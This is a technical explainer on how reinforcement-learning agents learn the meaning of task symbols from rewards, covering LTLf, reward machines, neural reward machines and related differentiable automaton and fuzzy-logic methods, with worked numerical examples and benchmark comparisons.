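# Learning what task symbols mean while learning the task: symbol grounding in reinforcement learning with temporal logic and reward machines

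## Tasks written in symbols and agents that see only images

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Someone has to write the reward, and for the many tasks that have an order to them (fetch this, then go there, and never touch that), researchers have borrowed formal languages from logic and computer science that state the conditions exactly. Statements in these languages consist of symbols such as "door" or "lava", but the agent receives pixels or sensor readings, so the symbols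 have to be connected to what it observes. A small group of methods, many of them from Sapienza University of Rome, trains that connection using only the reward and the known structure of the task.

The standard example in this work is a grid world modelled on the video game Minecraft. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) places a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell on the grid and leaves the other cells empty. A robot moves from cell to cell and at each step receives an image of the grid that includes the robot. It must visit the pickaxe and the gem in either order, then the door, without ever stepping on the lava. A shorter task, in which the robot goes to the pickaxe and then the door while avoiding the lava, is enough to show the mechanics.

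Suppose the robot is standing on the door. It has finished the task and should get its reward only if it has already been to the pickaxe. The image is the same either way. As Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) point out in *Neural Reward Machines*, it shows which item the robot is on now but not which items it visited before. A reward that depends on history is non-Markovian, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

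One remedy is a recurrent neural network, which compresses past observations into a running summary. It requires no knowledge of the task, but the summary may leave out information the task depends on. The other remedy is to specify the task formally and use a small automaton as the memory.

### The task as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Its version for finite sequences, LTLf, suits episodes that end. A formula is true or false of a trace, the sequence of symbols that an episode produces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define the operators position by position, and three of them recur in the work on grounding:

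- *Eventually*, written F φ, holds at a position if φ holds there or at some later position of the trace.
- *Always*, written G φ, holds at a position if φ holds there and at every later position up to the last.
- *Until*, written φ U ψ, holds at a position if ψ holds there or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one, counting from the present.

"Until" is the basic operator. F φ abbreviates "true until φ", and G φ abbreviates "not eventually not φ". A formula is true of the whole trace if it holds at the first position.

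The robot's task then becomes F(pickaxe ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava, which means that the robot reaches the pickaxe at some point, reaches the door at that point or later, and is never on lava. Umili and colleagues include this pattern among their test tasks in *Neural Reward Machines*. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) write a similar task with "until" in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*. For the pickaxe and the door, their form would be ¬lava U (pickaxe ∧ (¬lava U door)). The two formulas are not quite equivalent, because the first forbids lava to the end of the trace and the second only until the robot reaches the door. The difference disappears if the episode stops at success, as it does in their experiments.

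LTLf can describe errands with a beginning and an end, but not endless patrols, because its formulas are interpreted over finite traces. On an infinite trace, "always eventually door" means that the robot keeps returning to the door forever. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace the same formula only requires the robot to be at the door at the last step.

### The formula as a machine with memory

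A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including one initial state, and a transition function that gives the next state for each current state and incoming symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if it is in one of them when the trace ends. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though Umili and colleagues note in *DeepDFA* that it is often quite small in practice.

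A Moore machine replaces the verdict "accept" or "reject" with an output attached to each state. If the outputs are rewards, the result is a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account and defines a more general machine, in which each state outputs a reward function instead of a number. The work on learning symbols mostly uses the Moore form, where the reward depends only on the machine state.

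Four machine states are enough for the robot's task. The table shows the next state for each symbol, and its last column shows the reward the machine gives when it enters or stays in a state. The rewards are 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, the same values that Pannacci and colleagues use.

| Machine state | pickaxe | gem | door | lava | empty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
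| 0: nothing done yet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: pickaxe visited | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2: door visited after the pickaxe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3: lava touched | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

On the trace empty, pickaxe, gem, empty, door, the machine starts in state 0 and stays there on "empty". "Pickaxe" moves it to state 1, where it stays on "gem" and "empty", and "door" moves it to state 2. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. On the trace empty, door, pickaxe, lava, the early visit to the door changes nothing, since the row for state 0 maps "door" back to state 0. "Pickaxe" then moves the machine to state 1, and "lava" moves it to state 3, which it cannot leave. The last reward is −1.

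These rewards are sparse because they arrive only at success or failure. A designer can also assign higher values to states closer to the accepting one, so that the agent already receives some reward for reaching the pickaxe. Such a dense reward makes the policy easier to learn and reveals more about which symbols have occurred.

The machine state provides the memory that the image lacks. With this state added to the observation, the policy can send the robot towards the pickaxe in state 0 and towards the door in state 1, even when the two images are identical. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that pairs of environment state and machine state form an ordinary Markov decision process, which the usual algorithms are designed for, and that a policy earns the same expected return in it as in the original problem. Because the memory is finite, no reward machine can express a reward that depends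 on an unlimited count, such as the number of times the robot has passed a certain cell.

### Who has the labels

The machine cannot work without symbols, which the labeling function supplies. This function is the true map from what the agent observes to the symbol that holds at that moment. In the grid world, it takes an image and returns "pickaxe", "gem", "door", "lava" or "empty".

Most research on reward machines assumes that the labeling function is given. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that a user has to write one for each environment and task. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, add that labeling functions often read the environment's internal state, such as the coordinates of objects in a simulator, which may be unavailable to a robot with a camera. According to Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward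 Machines*, much of the literature assumes that the task specification is given and that its propositions are observable, perfectly or with some noise. Many earlier methods that drop one of these assumptions still need the other.

The methods covered here mostly keep the specification and drop the labels. The designer writes the formula and knows which things in the world "door" and "lava" refer to. The environment gives the rewards that the machine would emit on the true trace, so it uses the true labeling function, at least implicitly. The agent has the formula or the automaton, with all its states, transitions and reward values, but it receives only rewards and unlabeled images. It therefore knows every row and column of the table, but not which images belong under which heading.

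The agent can train a grounder, a classifier that outputs a probability for each symbol given an image. A differentiable version of the automaton turns those probabilities into predicted rewards, and the agent uses the difference between predicted and received rewards to correct the classifier. Meanwhile, the policy has to rely on an automaton state computed from the grounder's predictions, which are close to random at the start.

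This setting is somewhat artificial in a simulator, because a program that can give the right reward already has the robot's location and could pass the label on. The setting makes more sense when rewards are easier to get than labels, as when a person judges only whether an errand succeeded, or when rewards are available during training but not afterwards. Umili and colleagues give another reason in *DeepDFA*: temporal knowledge often carries over from one domain to another, while perception is specific to each. For example, "pickaxe, then door, no lava" is the same formula in a cartoon grid and in a photograph, so only the grounder has to change.

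In related research, the agent also lacks the true labeling function but has a detector that is sometimes wrong. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining robot that must dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The robot has a prior belief about how likely each cell is to yield gold, and for one pyrite cell that probability is 0.6. If it treats every cell with a probability of at least 0.5 as gold, it digs there, moves its reward machine to "gold obtained" and heads for the depot with pyrite. Each machine state depends on the previous one, so one wrong label affects every state that follows.

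Keeping probabilities instead of making hard decisions does not fully solve this problem. Suppose the robot digs twice in the same cell and treats the two digs as independent chances. Its belief that it holds gold rises from 0.6 to 0.84, although the second dig revealed nothing new. Li and colleagues identify such correlated errors as a pitfall of the obvious methods. They also prove that in a fully observable environment, access to the true labels does not change the optimal behaviour. An agent that remembers its whole history could in principle do equally well without them. Labels, and guesses at labels, are useful because they make that behaviour easier to learn.

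Other work also starts from a detector. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) learn the reward machine itself from the output of unreliable sensors. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon use a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to identify the steps of an episode at which each proposition holds. To correct for its mistakes, they estimate its true and false positive rates by comparing its answers with true labels on a set of trajectories, so the method still needs some labels.

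The larger difference is that a grounder trained on rewards makes no use of the symbols' names. A vision-language model finds the door because it has learned from text and pictures what people call a door. With the grounder, the designer could rename the five symbols a, b, c, d and e, and training would run exactly as before, because only its column in the table distinguishes each symbol from the others.

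### One symbol at a time

The table has one column per symbol, so it works only if exactly one symbol holds at each step. Some papers call this the simplicity assumption and others the Declare assumption. The grid world satisfies it because the robot occupies one cell, a cell holds at most one item, and "empty" covers the remaining cells. Grounding is then ordinary classification, here with five classes, and the probabilities for each image add up to one. Pannacci and colleagues preserve the assumption in their second environment, a continuous plane with coloured circular zones, by keeping the zones from overlapping.

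Reward machines in general do not require exactly one symbol to hold at each step. In the office world of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the labeling function returns a set of propositions, and a transition can carry a condition such as "at the office and not on a decoration". Pannacci and colleagues note that the one-symbol form loses no generality, since every combination of propositions can be declared a separate symbol. This preserves what the formalism can express, but n propositions can produce up to 2^n classes, and the same rewards must then be enough to distinguish many more classes.

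The number of possible combinations depends on the domain. Umili and colleagues' *DeepDFA* uses surveillance videos of two people, described by nine propositions: four possible activities for each person, and whether the two are close together. Nine propositions allow 512 combinations of true and false. But a person cannot walk and run at once, and if each person is doing exactly one of the four activities, only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations remain. The designer had to supply this knowledge about people in addition to the temporal rule.

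Even with one symbol at a time, the reward may not determine what each symbol means. In the table, the columns for "gem" and "empty" are identical. A grounder that labels every gem as an empty cell will therefore predict every reward correctly on any trace the robot could produce, and the policy built on it will complete the task. The mistake becomes apparent only when someone reads the labels or reuses the grounder for a task in which the gem matters. Researchers call such wrong but successful assignments reasoning shortcuts. The gem is a mild case, since this task never mentions it. It remains an open question when a grounder trained only to predict rewards will learn the meanings the designer intended, and how anyone could tell if it has not.

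## Turning the task automaton into a trainable layer

The robot's transition table needs one symbol at each step, but a grounder supplies only probabilities. Looking up the most probable symbol would give a usable machine state, but the grounder could then learn nothing from the reward. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which requires the derivative of the error with respect to each weight. A slight change in a weight almost never changes which symbol is most probable, so the machine state, the predicted reward and the error stay the same, and the derivative is zero.

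The neural reward machine (NRM) carries the probabilities through the automaton instead. *Visual Reward Machines*, by Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, presented a first version in 2023, with an image-recognition network as the grounder. The name NRM dates from the 2024 paper by Umili and colleagues. In *DeepDFA*, Umili and colleagues use the name DeepDFA for the automaton layer alone (DFA stands for deterministic finite automaton) and keep "NRM" for the layer combined with a grounder in reinforcement learning. The equations in the three papers differ only in notation.

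### The automaton as a set of matrices

The layer stores a belief, a row vector with one probability for each machine state. At the start of an episode, the initial state has probability 1. Each symbol k has a transition matrix Tₖ, whose entry (i, j) is 1 if k takes the machine from state i to state j, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the belief by Tₖ moves each state's probability to that state's successor under k and adds the probabilities of states that share a successor.

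Let xₜ be the observation at step t, g the grounder and θ its weights. The whole model is then:

- **pₜ = g(xₜ; θ)**. The grounder turns the observation into a probability pₜ[k] for each symbol k.
- **qₜ = Σₖ pₜ[k] · (qₜ₋₁ Tₖ)**. For every symbol, the layer computes the belief that would follow if that symbol held. It then averages these beliefs, using the grounder's probabilities as weights.
- **rₜ = qₜ R**. The reward matrix R has one row for each machine state and one column for each distinct reward value, with a 1 where the state emits that value. The product is a probability for each possible reward.
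- **L = −Σₜ ln rₜ[reward observed at step t]**. This is the cross-entropy loss. It is zero if the model gave every observed reward a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches 0.

Treating reward values as classes separates situations that an average would merge. If success and failure are equally likely, the expected reward is 0, the same as for a robot that has certainly achieved nothing yet, but the distribution rₜ differs between the two cases. Parac and colleagues use the expectation instead, because their agent needs a single number to maximize. They weight each transition's reward by the probability of the machine state before it and the probability of the label that triggers it.

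To write a known task into the layer, the designer copies the table into the matrices. The robot's task has five symbols and four machine states, so it needs five 4 × 4 matrices, with 80 entries in total. Twenty entries are 1, one for each cell of the table that names a next state. Umili and colleagues call this step knowledge injection. They then freeze the matrices and start the grounder with random weights. The equations linking the grounder to the predicted reward use only addition and multiplication, so standard software can compute derivatives with respect to θ. Training can change only θ, so it can correct a wrong reward prediction only by changing how the grounder maps images to symbols, not by changing the task.

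The rows of the matrices can hold probabilities instead of a single 1 and zeros. If a door jams one time in ten, the row for state 1 under "door" could put 0.9 on state 2 and leave 0.1 on state 1. The *DeepDFA* paper points out that its layer can represent such probabilistic rules, though its experiments use only deterministic ones.

### A worked example

For example, in the task "a, then b", the machine starts in state 0, moves to state 1 when a occurs, and then moves to state 2 when b occurs. The symbols are a, b and empty, and the reward is 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere. Each column below is the transition matrix of one symbol, written row by row.

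| From state | T for a | T for b | T for empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The agent sees two images. For image 1, the grounder gives a, b and empty the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The belief starts at (1, 0, 0). The symbol a would move it to (0, 1, 0), while b and empty would leave it where it is. The weighted sum is

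0.5 · (0, 1, 0) + 0.3 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.2 · (1, 0, 0) = (0.5, 0.5, 0).

For image 2, the grounder gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). From the belief (0.5, 0.5, 0), the symbol a would lead to (0, 1, 0), b to (0.5, 0, 0.5) and empty to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The new belief is

0.2 · (0, 1, 0) + 0.6 · (0.5, 0, 0.5) + 0.2 · (0.5, 0.5, 0) = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

The predicted probability of success is therefore 0.3. Listing the nine possible two-symbol traces confirms this. Only the trace a, b ends in state 2, and its probability is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Four traces end in state 1, and their probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 also add up to 0.3. The remaining four end in state 0, with a total probability of 0.4.

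Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024), whose *NeSyA* is a closely related layer, prove that, in general, the belief in a machine state equals the total probability of all traces that lead to it. The recursion makes that sum practical to compute. With five symbols and 30 steps there are about 9 × 10²⁰ traces, but for the robot's four machine states the update needs only a few thousand multiplications. The calculation is nearly the same as in a hidden Markov model, a classic statistical model of sequences. The difference, according to Manginas and colleagues, is that here the observation drives the change of state, whereas in a hidden Markov model the state produces the observation.

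Suppose the environment gives a reward of 0 after image 1 and 1 after image 2. The model gave the 0 a probability of 1, because this task can't be finished in one step, so that reward adds nothing to the loss. It gave the 1 a probability of p₁[a] · p₂[b] = 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3, which adds −ln 0.3, about 1.20. The loss is therefore −ln p₁[a] − ln p₂[b]. Its derivative is −1/0.5 = −2 with respect to p₁[a] and −1/0.6, about −1.67, with respect to p₂[b]. Both are negative, so raising either probability lowers the loss. The derivative for image 1 is larger in magnitude because the grounder gave its symbol a lower probability.

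The network computes a score for each symbol and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores for a, b and empty are (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for image 1 and (0.2, −0.4, 0.2) for image 2. Supervised training would produce the same derivatives if a person had labeled image 1 "a" and image 2 "b". If the scores could change independently, one step of size 1 against these derivatives would raise p₁[a] from 0.50 to 0.68, p₂[b] from 0.60 to 0.73, and the predicted probability of success from 0.30 to 0.50. In a real network all images share the same weights, so the grounder generalizes because each step also changes the output for similar images.

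A failure is much less informative. If the second reward had been 0, the loss would have been −ln 0.7, about 0.36, with derivatives of about +0.86 and +0.71. Training would then lower both probabilities. But eight of the nine traces fit a failure, so the reward rules out only the trace in which a is followed by b.

### How the order in a formula labels single images

Success after two images is an unusually clear case because only one trace explains it. In longer episodes many traces fit the same reward, and a general rule describes what the grounder learns from them. For a single observed reward, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of symbol k on image t is

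pₜ[k] − P(image t shows k, given the observed reward).

The conditional probability is the share of traces in which position t holds k, among all traces that would have produced the observed reward, weighted by the grounder's current output. In supervised learning, this term would be 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, whereas here the automaton provides an estimate between 0 and 1.

Suppose an untrained grounder gives each symbol a probability of 1/3 on every image, and the agent learns only that a three-image episode ended in success. Of the 27 possible traces, seven satisfy "a, then b". Among those seven, the shares are:

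| | a | b | empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 5/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Image 2 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| Image 3 | 1/7 | 5/7 | 1/7 |

Before the grounder has learned anything about the images, the order of the two symbols in the formula already makes the first image more likely to be a and the last more likely to be b. The middle image is equally likely to be either. Over many episodes, the same picture of a door or a pickaxe appears in different positions and alongside different images, and the graded guesses about it accumulate in the shared weights.

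Rewards at every step narrow the guesses further. If the rewards were 0, 0 and 1, success came at image 3, and only four traces remain: (a, a, b), (a, empty, b), (b, a, b) and (empty, a, b). The middle image is not b in any of them. The loss does not use this fact fully, because it adds up a separate term for each step instead of scoring the whole reward sequence. Even so, training now raises the middle image's score for a more than ten times as strongly as its score for b.

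The grounder also learns from prohibitions. In the robot's task, suppose an untrained grounder gives each of the five symbols a probability of 0.2, and the robot is still receiving a reward of 0 at step 30. Any trace containing lava would have led to −1, so the layer gives the observed reward a probability of at most 0.8³⁰, about 0.001, and the loss for that step is at least 6.7. The reward of 0 rules out lava in all 30 images, so training lowers the lava score on each.

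The rule for the derivative also explains why the robot's reward cannot distinguish gems from empty cells. The two symbols have identical columns in the table and identical matrices. Conditioning on any reward therefore leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the grounder's output, so the reward cannot correct a wrong ratio. When training raises both symbols' scores, it even raises the higher one by more.

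### The softmax temperature

The published equations also apply a softmax with a temperature τ between 0 and 1 to each row of the matrices, so a row with adjustable parameters θ becomes softmax(θ/τ). For the parameters (2, 1, 0), a temperature of 1 gives (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), while 0.5 gives (0.87, 0.12, 0.02). At 0.1, the row is (1, 0, 0) to two decimals. Lowering the temperature thus makes the probabilistic automaton almost deterministic.

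The temperature is useful when the transitions have to be learned. Gradient descent needs soft rows, because a row that is almost exactly (1, 0, 0) barely responds to small changes in its parameters. The finished automaton, however, should have definite transitions, and rounding the rows after training may change its behavior. In a 2024 paper on learning automata, also titled *DeepDFA*, Umili and colleagues start at a temperature of 1 and multiply it by 0.999 after each pass over the training data. They warn that starting with a low temperature can prevent learning. With their limit of 200 passes, the temperature falls only to about 0.82, but they observe that the soft and rounded machines already have matching accuracy at a temperature of around 0.8. After training, they read off the final automaton at a temperature of 10⁻⁵. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* also applies the temperature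 to the grounder, so that it gradually settles on one symbol per step.

When the automaton is known, its matrix rows are already definite and need no sharpening, so Umili and colleagues say that the temperature schedule can be dropped. The 2026 *DeepDFA* paper still keeps the softmax in its equations, on the grounds that it does not affect the predictions of an injected machine. That is true only at a very low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the softmax turns the row (1, 0, 0) into about (0.58, 0.21, 0.21). If every matrix in the "a, then b" example went through it, then even with a perfect grounder, the layer would predict success with a probability of only about 0.5 after a and b, compared with about 0.4 after two empty images. Anyone implementing the layer with a known task should therefore leave out the softmax on the matrices or set the temperature close to zero.

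### Guesses that the layer treats as independent

The layer multiplies the probabilities of successive symbols, which assumes that the symbols at different steps are independent given the images. The layer also assumes that a single observation is enough to tell which symbol holds.

The independence assumption fails when the same image appears twice, as it did for the robot that dug twice in one cell. If the agent stands still for two steps in the "a, then b" task, and the grounder gives the image probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) both times, the layer computes a 0.25 chance of success. The true chance is zero, because the same image cannot mean a at the first step and b at the second.

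This error matters most while the grounder is uncertain. Once it gives every image a probability of 1 for the correct symbol, only one trace is left and assuming independence causes no error. If a detector never becomes certain, the error can persist. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an earlier paper on the gold-digging robot, a belief update that assumed independence performed poorly overall in a small grid world when the gold detector made errors. With perfect labels, every method tested came close to the optimum. One comparison method used the fact that repeated digs in the same square must give the same answer, but the paper notes that this is hard to do unless the environment is small enough to list every state.

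That result does not apply directly to an NRM, because the experiment used a fixed detector and an NRM's grounder keeps learning. It still suggests that the belief is least reliable early in training, when a policy that relies on it has the least other information.

When several propositions can hold at once, a method may need a further independence assumption. *NeSyA* allows this case and attaches a logical condition to each transition. In its running example, about a driver, one condition is "not fast, and tired or blocked". If the network gives "tired", "blocked" and "fast" probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the transition has a probability of 0.4 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.344. This calculation treats the three propositions as independent within a single image, although a blocked road probably makes fast driving less likely. The NRM's single softmax over mutually exclusive symbols does not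 need this assumption, but it requires a larger set of symbols.

### The price of states and symbols

The transition matrices contain one entry for each symbol and each pair of machine states, so their size and the work per step grow in proportion to the number of symbols and to the square of the number of states. For the surveillance videos, with a three-state automaton, cutting the symbols from 512 to 32 reduces the entries from 4,608 to 288.

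The number of states is the greater concern. An LTLf formula can cause doubly exponential growth in the worst case, but even ordinary tasks can cause exponential growth. If the agent must visit three items in any order, the automaton needs eight states, one for each set of items the agent could have visited. Each additional item adds only a short clause to the formula but doubles the number of states. With ten items there are 1,024 states, and each symbol's matrix has more than a million entries, nearly all of them zero.

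A finite automaton can also express some rules that LTLf cannot. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether the agent has visited the door an even number of times. The layer can represent these rules without any change.

Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, raise two objections to automaton layers. The automaton must be built before training, however large it is, and the belief must pass through the sequence one step at a time, which wastes parallel hardware. The second objection is somewhat overstated. The grounder can process all the images of an episode at once, and many episodes can run side by side. Because each update is a matrix multiplication, a program could also combine the steps in pairs, then in pairs of pairs. This requires multiplying whole matrices instead of a vector and a matrix, and the extra computation grows with the cube of the number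 of states, so it is acceptable only for small automata. For large ones, Andreoni and colleagues drop the automaton and evaluate the formula directly with fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true.

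## Learning symbols from labeled image sequences, without a policy

The methods that train a grounder and a policy together build on a simpler problem without a policy. The designer has a fixed collection of image sequences, each labeled as satisfying or violating the formula. The individual images have no labels, so the grounder has to learn what they show from the formula and the sequence labels. Poor exploration cannot harm the result, because the collection usually contains every short trace or a large sample of the possible traces.

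In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a factory. Each image shows cutting, welding, inspecting or packaging, and the rule forbids packaging before inspection. Suppose a sequence breaks the rule, but the grounder classifies the packaging image as welding. The rule then appears to hold, which contradicts the sequence's label, and the resulting error changes how the grounder classifies the images.

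In the digit addition task, an older version of the problem that does not involve time, a system learns to recognize images of handwritten digits from their sums alone. Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo, in *Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences* (2023), replaced addition with LTLf formulas, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Their method can learn from either a single label for whether the whole sequence satisfies the formula or an output at every step, such as a reward. Learning from a single label is harder because it provides at most one bit of information, however many images the sequence contains.

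### Fuzzy and probabilistic automata

Umili and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton and interpret it in fuzzy logic. An image network assigns each symbol a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Each automaton state also has a degree of truth, which starts at 1 for the initial state and 0 for the others. At the next step, the automaton is in state j if it was in some state i and the condition on the arrow from i to j holds. To evaluate this rule numerically, they replace "and" with multiplication and "or" with x + y − xy. The loss is one minus the degree of truth of the correct verdict, and training changes only the image network.

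The rule for "or" gives the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. But the routes into a machine state are mutually exclusive, because the machine cannot have been in two states at once, so their probabilities should be added. In the earlier worked example for "a, then b", the exact belief after two images was (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with state 1 receiving 0.1 from state 0 and 0.2 from itself. The fuzzy rule instead gives state 1 a value of 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28, so the three values add up to only 0.98. The shortfall can be much larger. For example, two routes with a value of 0.5 each give 0.75 instead of 1. The error also carries over to later steps.

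Manginas and colleagues use addition in NeSyA, so its beliefs are exact as long as the symbols are independent. Before training, NeSyA converts each condition, such as "tired or blocked", into a circuit of additions and multiplications that it reuses at every step. This avoids listing every true-false combination that satisfies the condition. General systems for probabilistic logic compute the same probabilities far more slowly. With the most complex rule and sequences of 30 images, one training update took 0.08 seconds in NeSyA and about 30 seconds in DeepStochLog, one of these general systems.

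Those timings come from an artificial driving task. Each image contains emojis, overlaid with random noise, that show which of three to five propositions, such as "tired" or "fast", are true. For each of three rules, the grounder learned from 100 sequences that satisfied the rule and 100 that violated it. NeSyA classified between 94% and 100% of new sequences correctly, and the fuzzy automaton between 50% and 98%. On the rule with six machine states and sequences of 30 images, NeSyA scored 97% and the fuzzy automaton 50%, the same as guessing.

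Manginas and colleagues credit the probabilistic semantics for this difference, but the loss function was probably more important. In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni and colleagues compared the original fuzzy automaton with a later version that rescales the state values at every step, adds up those of the accepting states and applies an ordinary cross-entropy loss. The later version recognized far more symbols, and the new loss accounted for most of the gain. With the new loss, fuzzy automata did about as well as NeSyA in most of the paper's tests.

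### Evaluating the formula directly

A formula is also a tree, with symbols at its leaves and operators at its branching points. A program can compute a degree of truth for the whole formula by working from the leaves to the root, without building an automaton. *T-ILR* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) was the first to use this approach. Its layer combines the formula φ and the verdict y into the statement "if φ holds then y, and if φ does not hold then not y". The layer sets y to 0 and looks for the smallest change to the truth values, including y, that makes the statement fully true. The new value of y is the predicted verdict. Finding the smallest change is intractable in general, so the layer approximates it by handling one connective at a time, since the problem has an exact solution for a single connective.

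In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni and colleagues drop this refinement step and use the formula's truth value as the prediction. They compare several ways of computing that value. T-ILR uses Gödel semantics, in which "and" is the minimum of two values and "or" is the maximum. Product semantics uses the same two rules as the fuzzy automaton.

The formula F(a ∧ F b), "a, then b", shows the difference. In the worked example, the grounder gave a, b and empty the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for image 1 and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for image 2. Under Gödel semantics, F b is 0.6 at both images, because 0.6 is the highest value of b from either image onward. So a ∧ F b is min(0.5, 0.6) = 0.5 at image 1 and min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.2 at image 2, and the whole formula takes the larger value, 0.5. Under product semantics, F b is 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.72 at image 1 and 0.6 at image 2. So a ∧ F b is 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 at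 image 1 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 at image 2, and the whole formula is 0.36 + 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.44.

Neither value is the true probability of success, which was 0.3. For training, however, the derivatives matter more than the value:

| | Value of the formula | Derivative for a, image 1 | b, image 1 | a, image 2 | b, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
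| Gödel | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the verdict is "satisfies", so image 1 must show a and image 2 must show b. Gödel semantics raises the score for a on image 1 but provides no signal for image 2, while product semantics provides a signal for both. Some of the product signal is misplaced because the evaluation doesn't account for each image showing only one symbol, but the softmax at the end of the grounder corrects most of this. On image 2, the score for b rises about six times as strongly as the score for a.

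The same happens in longer sequences. A minimum or maximum passes the derivative to only one of its inputs, so training on a sequence corrects the grounder on only one image, and the initial random weights largely determine which one. Andreoni and colleagues also test a third option, Łukasiewicz semantics, which adds truth values and cuts the result off at 0 or 1. For "always" over n images, the derivative is zero unless the average truth value exceeds (n − 1)/n. With ten images, the average must be above 0.9, and an untrained grounder rarely reaches that.

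Product semantics has a disadvantage. Andreoni and colleagues prove that all the usual equivalences between temporal operators hold under Gödel semantics, but some fail under the other two. The way the designer writes the task can therefore affect training. For example, F(a ∧ X F b), where X means "at the next step", requires b to come strictly after a. If only one symbol can hold at a time, this is the same task as F(a ∧ F b). For the two images above, however, product semantics gives 0.30 for the first formula and 0.44 for the second, while Gödel semantics gives 0.5 for both.

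All these methods soften the logic so that derivatives can pass through it. Abductive methods keep the logic exact and alternate between two steps, as Umili and colleagues describe. First, the classifier guesses a symbol for each image, and a reasoning module revises the guesses until they agree with the formula and the verdict. Then the classifier trains on the revised symbols as labels, and the cycle repeats. For example, if the classifier read a successful sequence as "empty, door" when the task was "pickaxe, then door", the module would change "empty" to "pickaxe". In longer sequences, many revisions fit the verdict equally well, and if the module chooses the wrong one, the classifier trains on wrong labels. The probabilistic layers instead spread probability over all the possibilities. According to Umili and colleagues in *DeepDFA*, few methods of either kind handle rules about time.

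### Handwritten digits and surveillance videos

The standard test combines MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with Declare, a set of formula templates for describing business processes. One template is "response", G(a → F b), which requires b to follow every a at some point. Each template has two symbols, which the experimenters replace with images of two different digits. Umili and colleagues introduced this test and found that their fuzzy automaton classified sequences better than recurrent networks, learned from less data and could recognize single images accurately without training on labels for individual images.

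Andreoni and colleagues repeated the test for *T-ILR* with 20 formulas and all traces of one to four symbols, and measured accuracy on single images. When only one symbol could hold at a time, T-ILR averaged 87.9% and the fuzzy automaton 84.1%. When both symbols could hold at once, they averaged 83.7% and 76.8%. T-ILR's lead in the first setting was modest, since it did better on 9 of the 20 formulas and worse on 6.

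Larger alphabets were much harder. With four mutually exclusive symbols and sequences of up to 20 images, T-ILR recognized 60.5% of the images, while the fuzzy automaton recognized 25.3%, about the same as guessing. Training took an average of 4 minutes for T-ILR and 45 for the automaton, whose training exceeded the one-hour limit on two of the five formulas. Andreoni and colleagues note that the number of possible traces grows exponentially, while each sequence still has only a single yes-or-no label.

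In *DeepDFA*, Umili and colleagues used the same kind of test to check whether the grounder and automaton together could handle sequences longer than those in training. They trained on all traces of one to five symbols (only 62 when a and b are mutually exclusive) and tested on sequences of 10 and 15 new images. Averaged over 20 formulas, DeepDFA classified sequences much better than the fuzzy automaton and slightly better than NeSyA. It also outperformed all the purely neural models.

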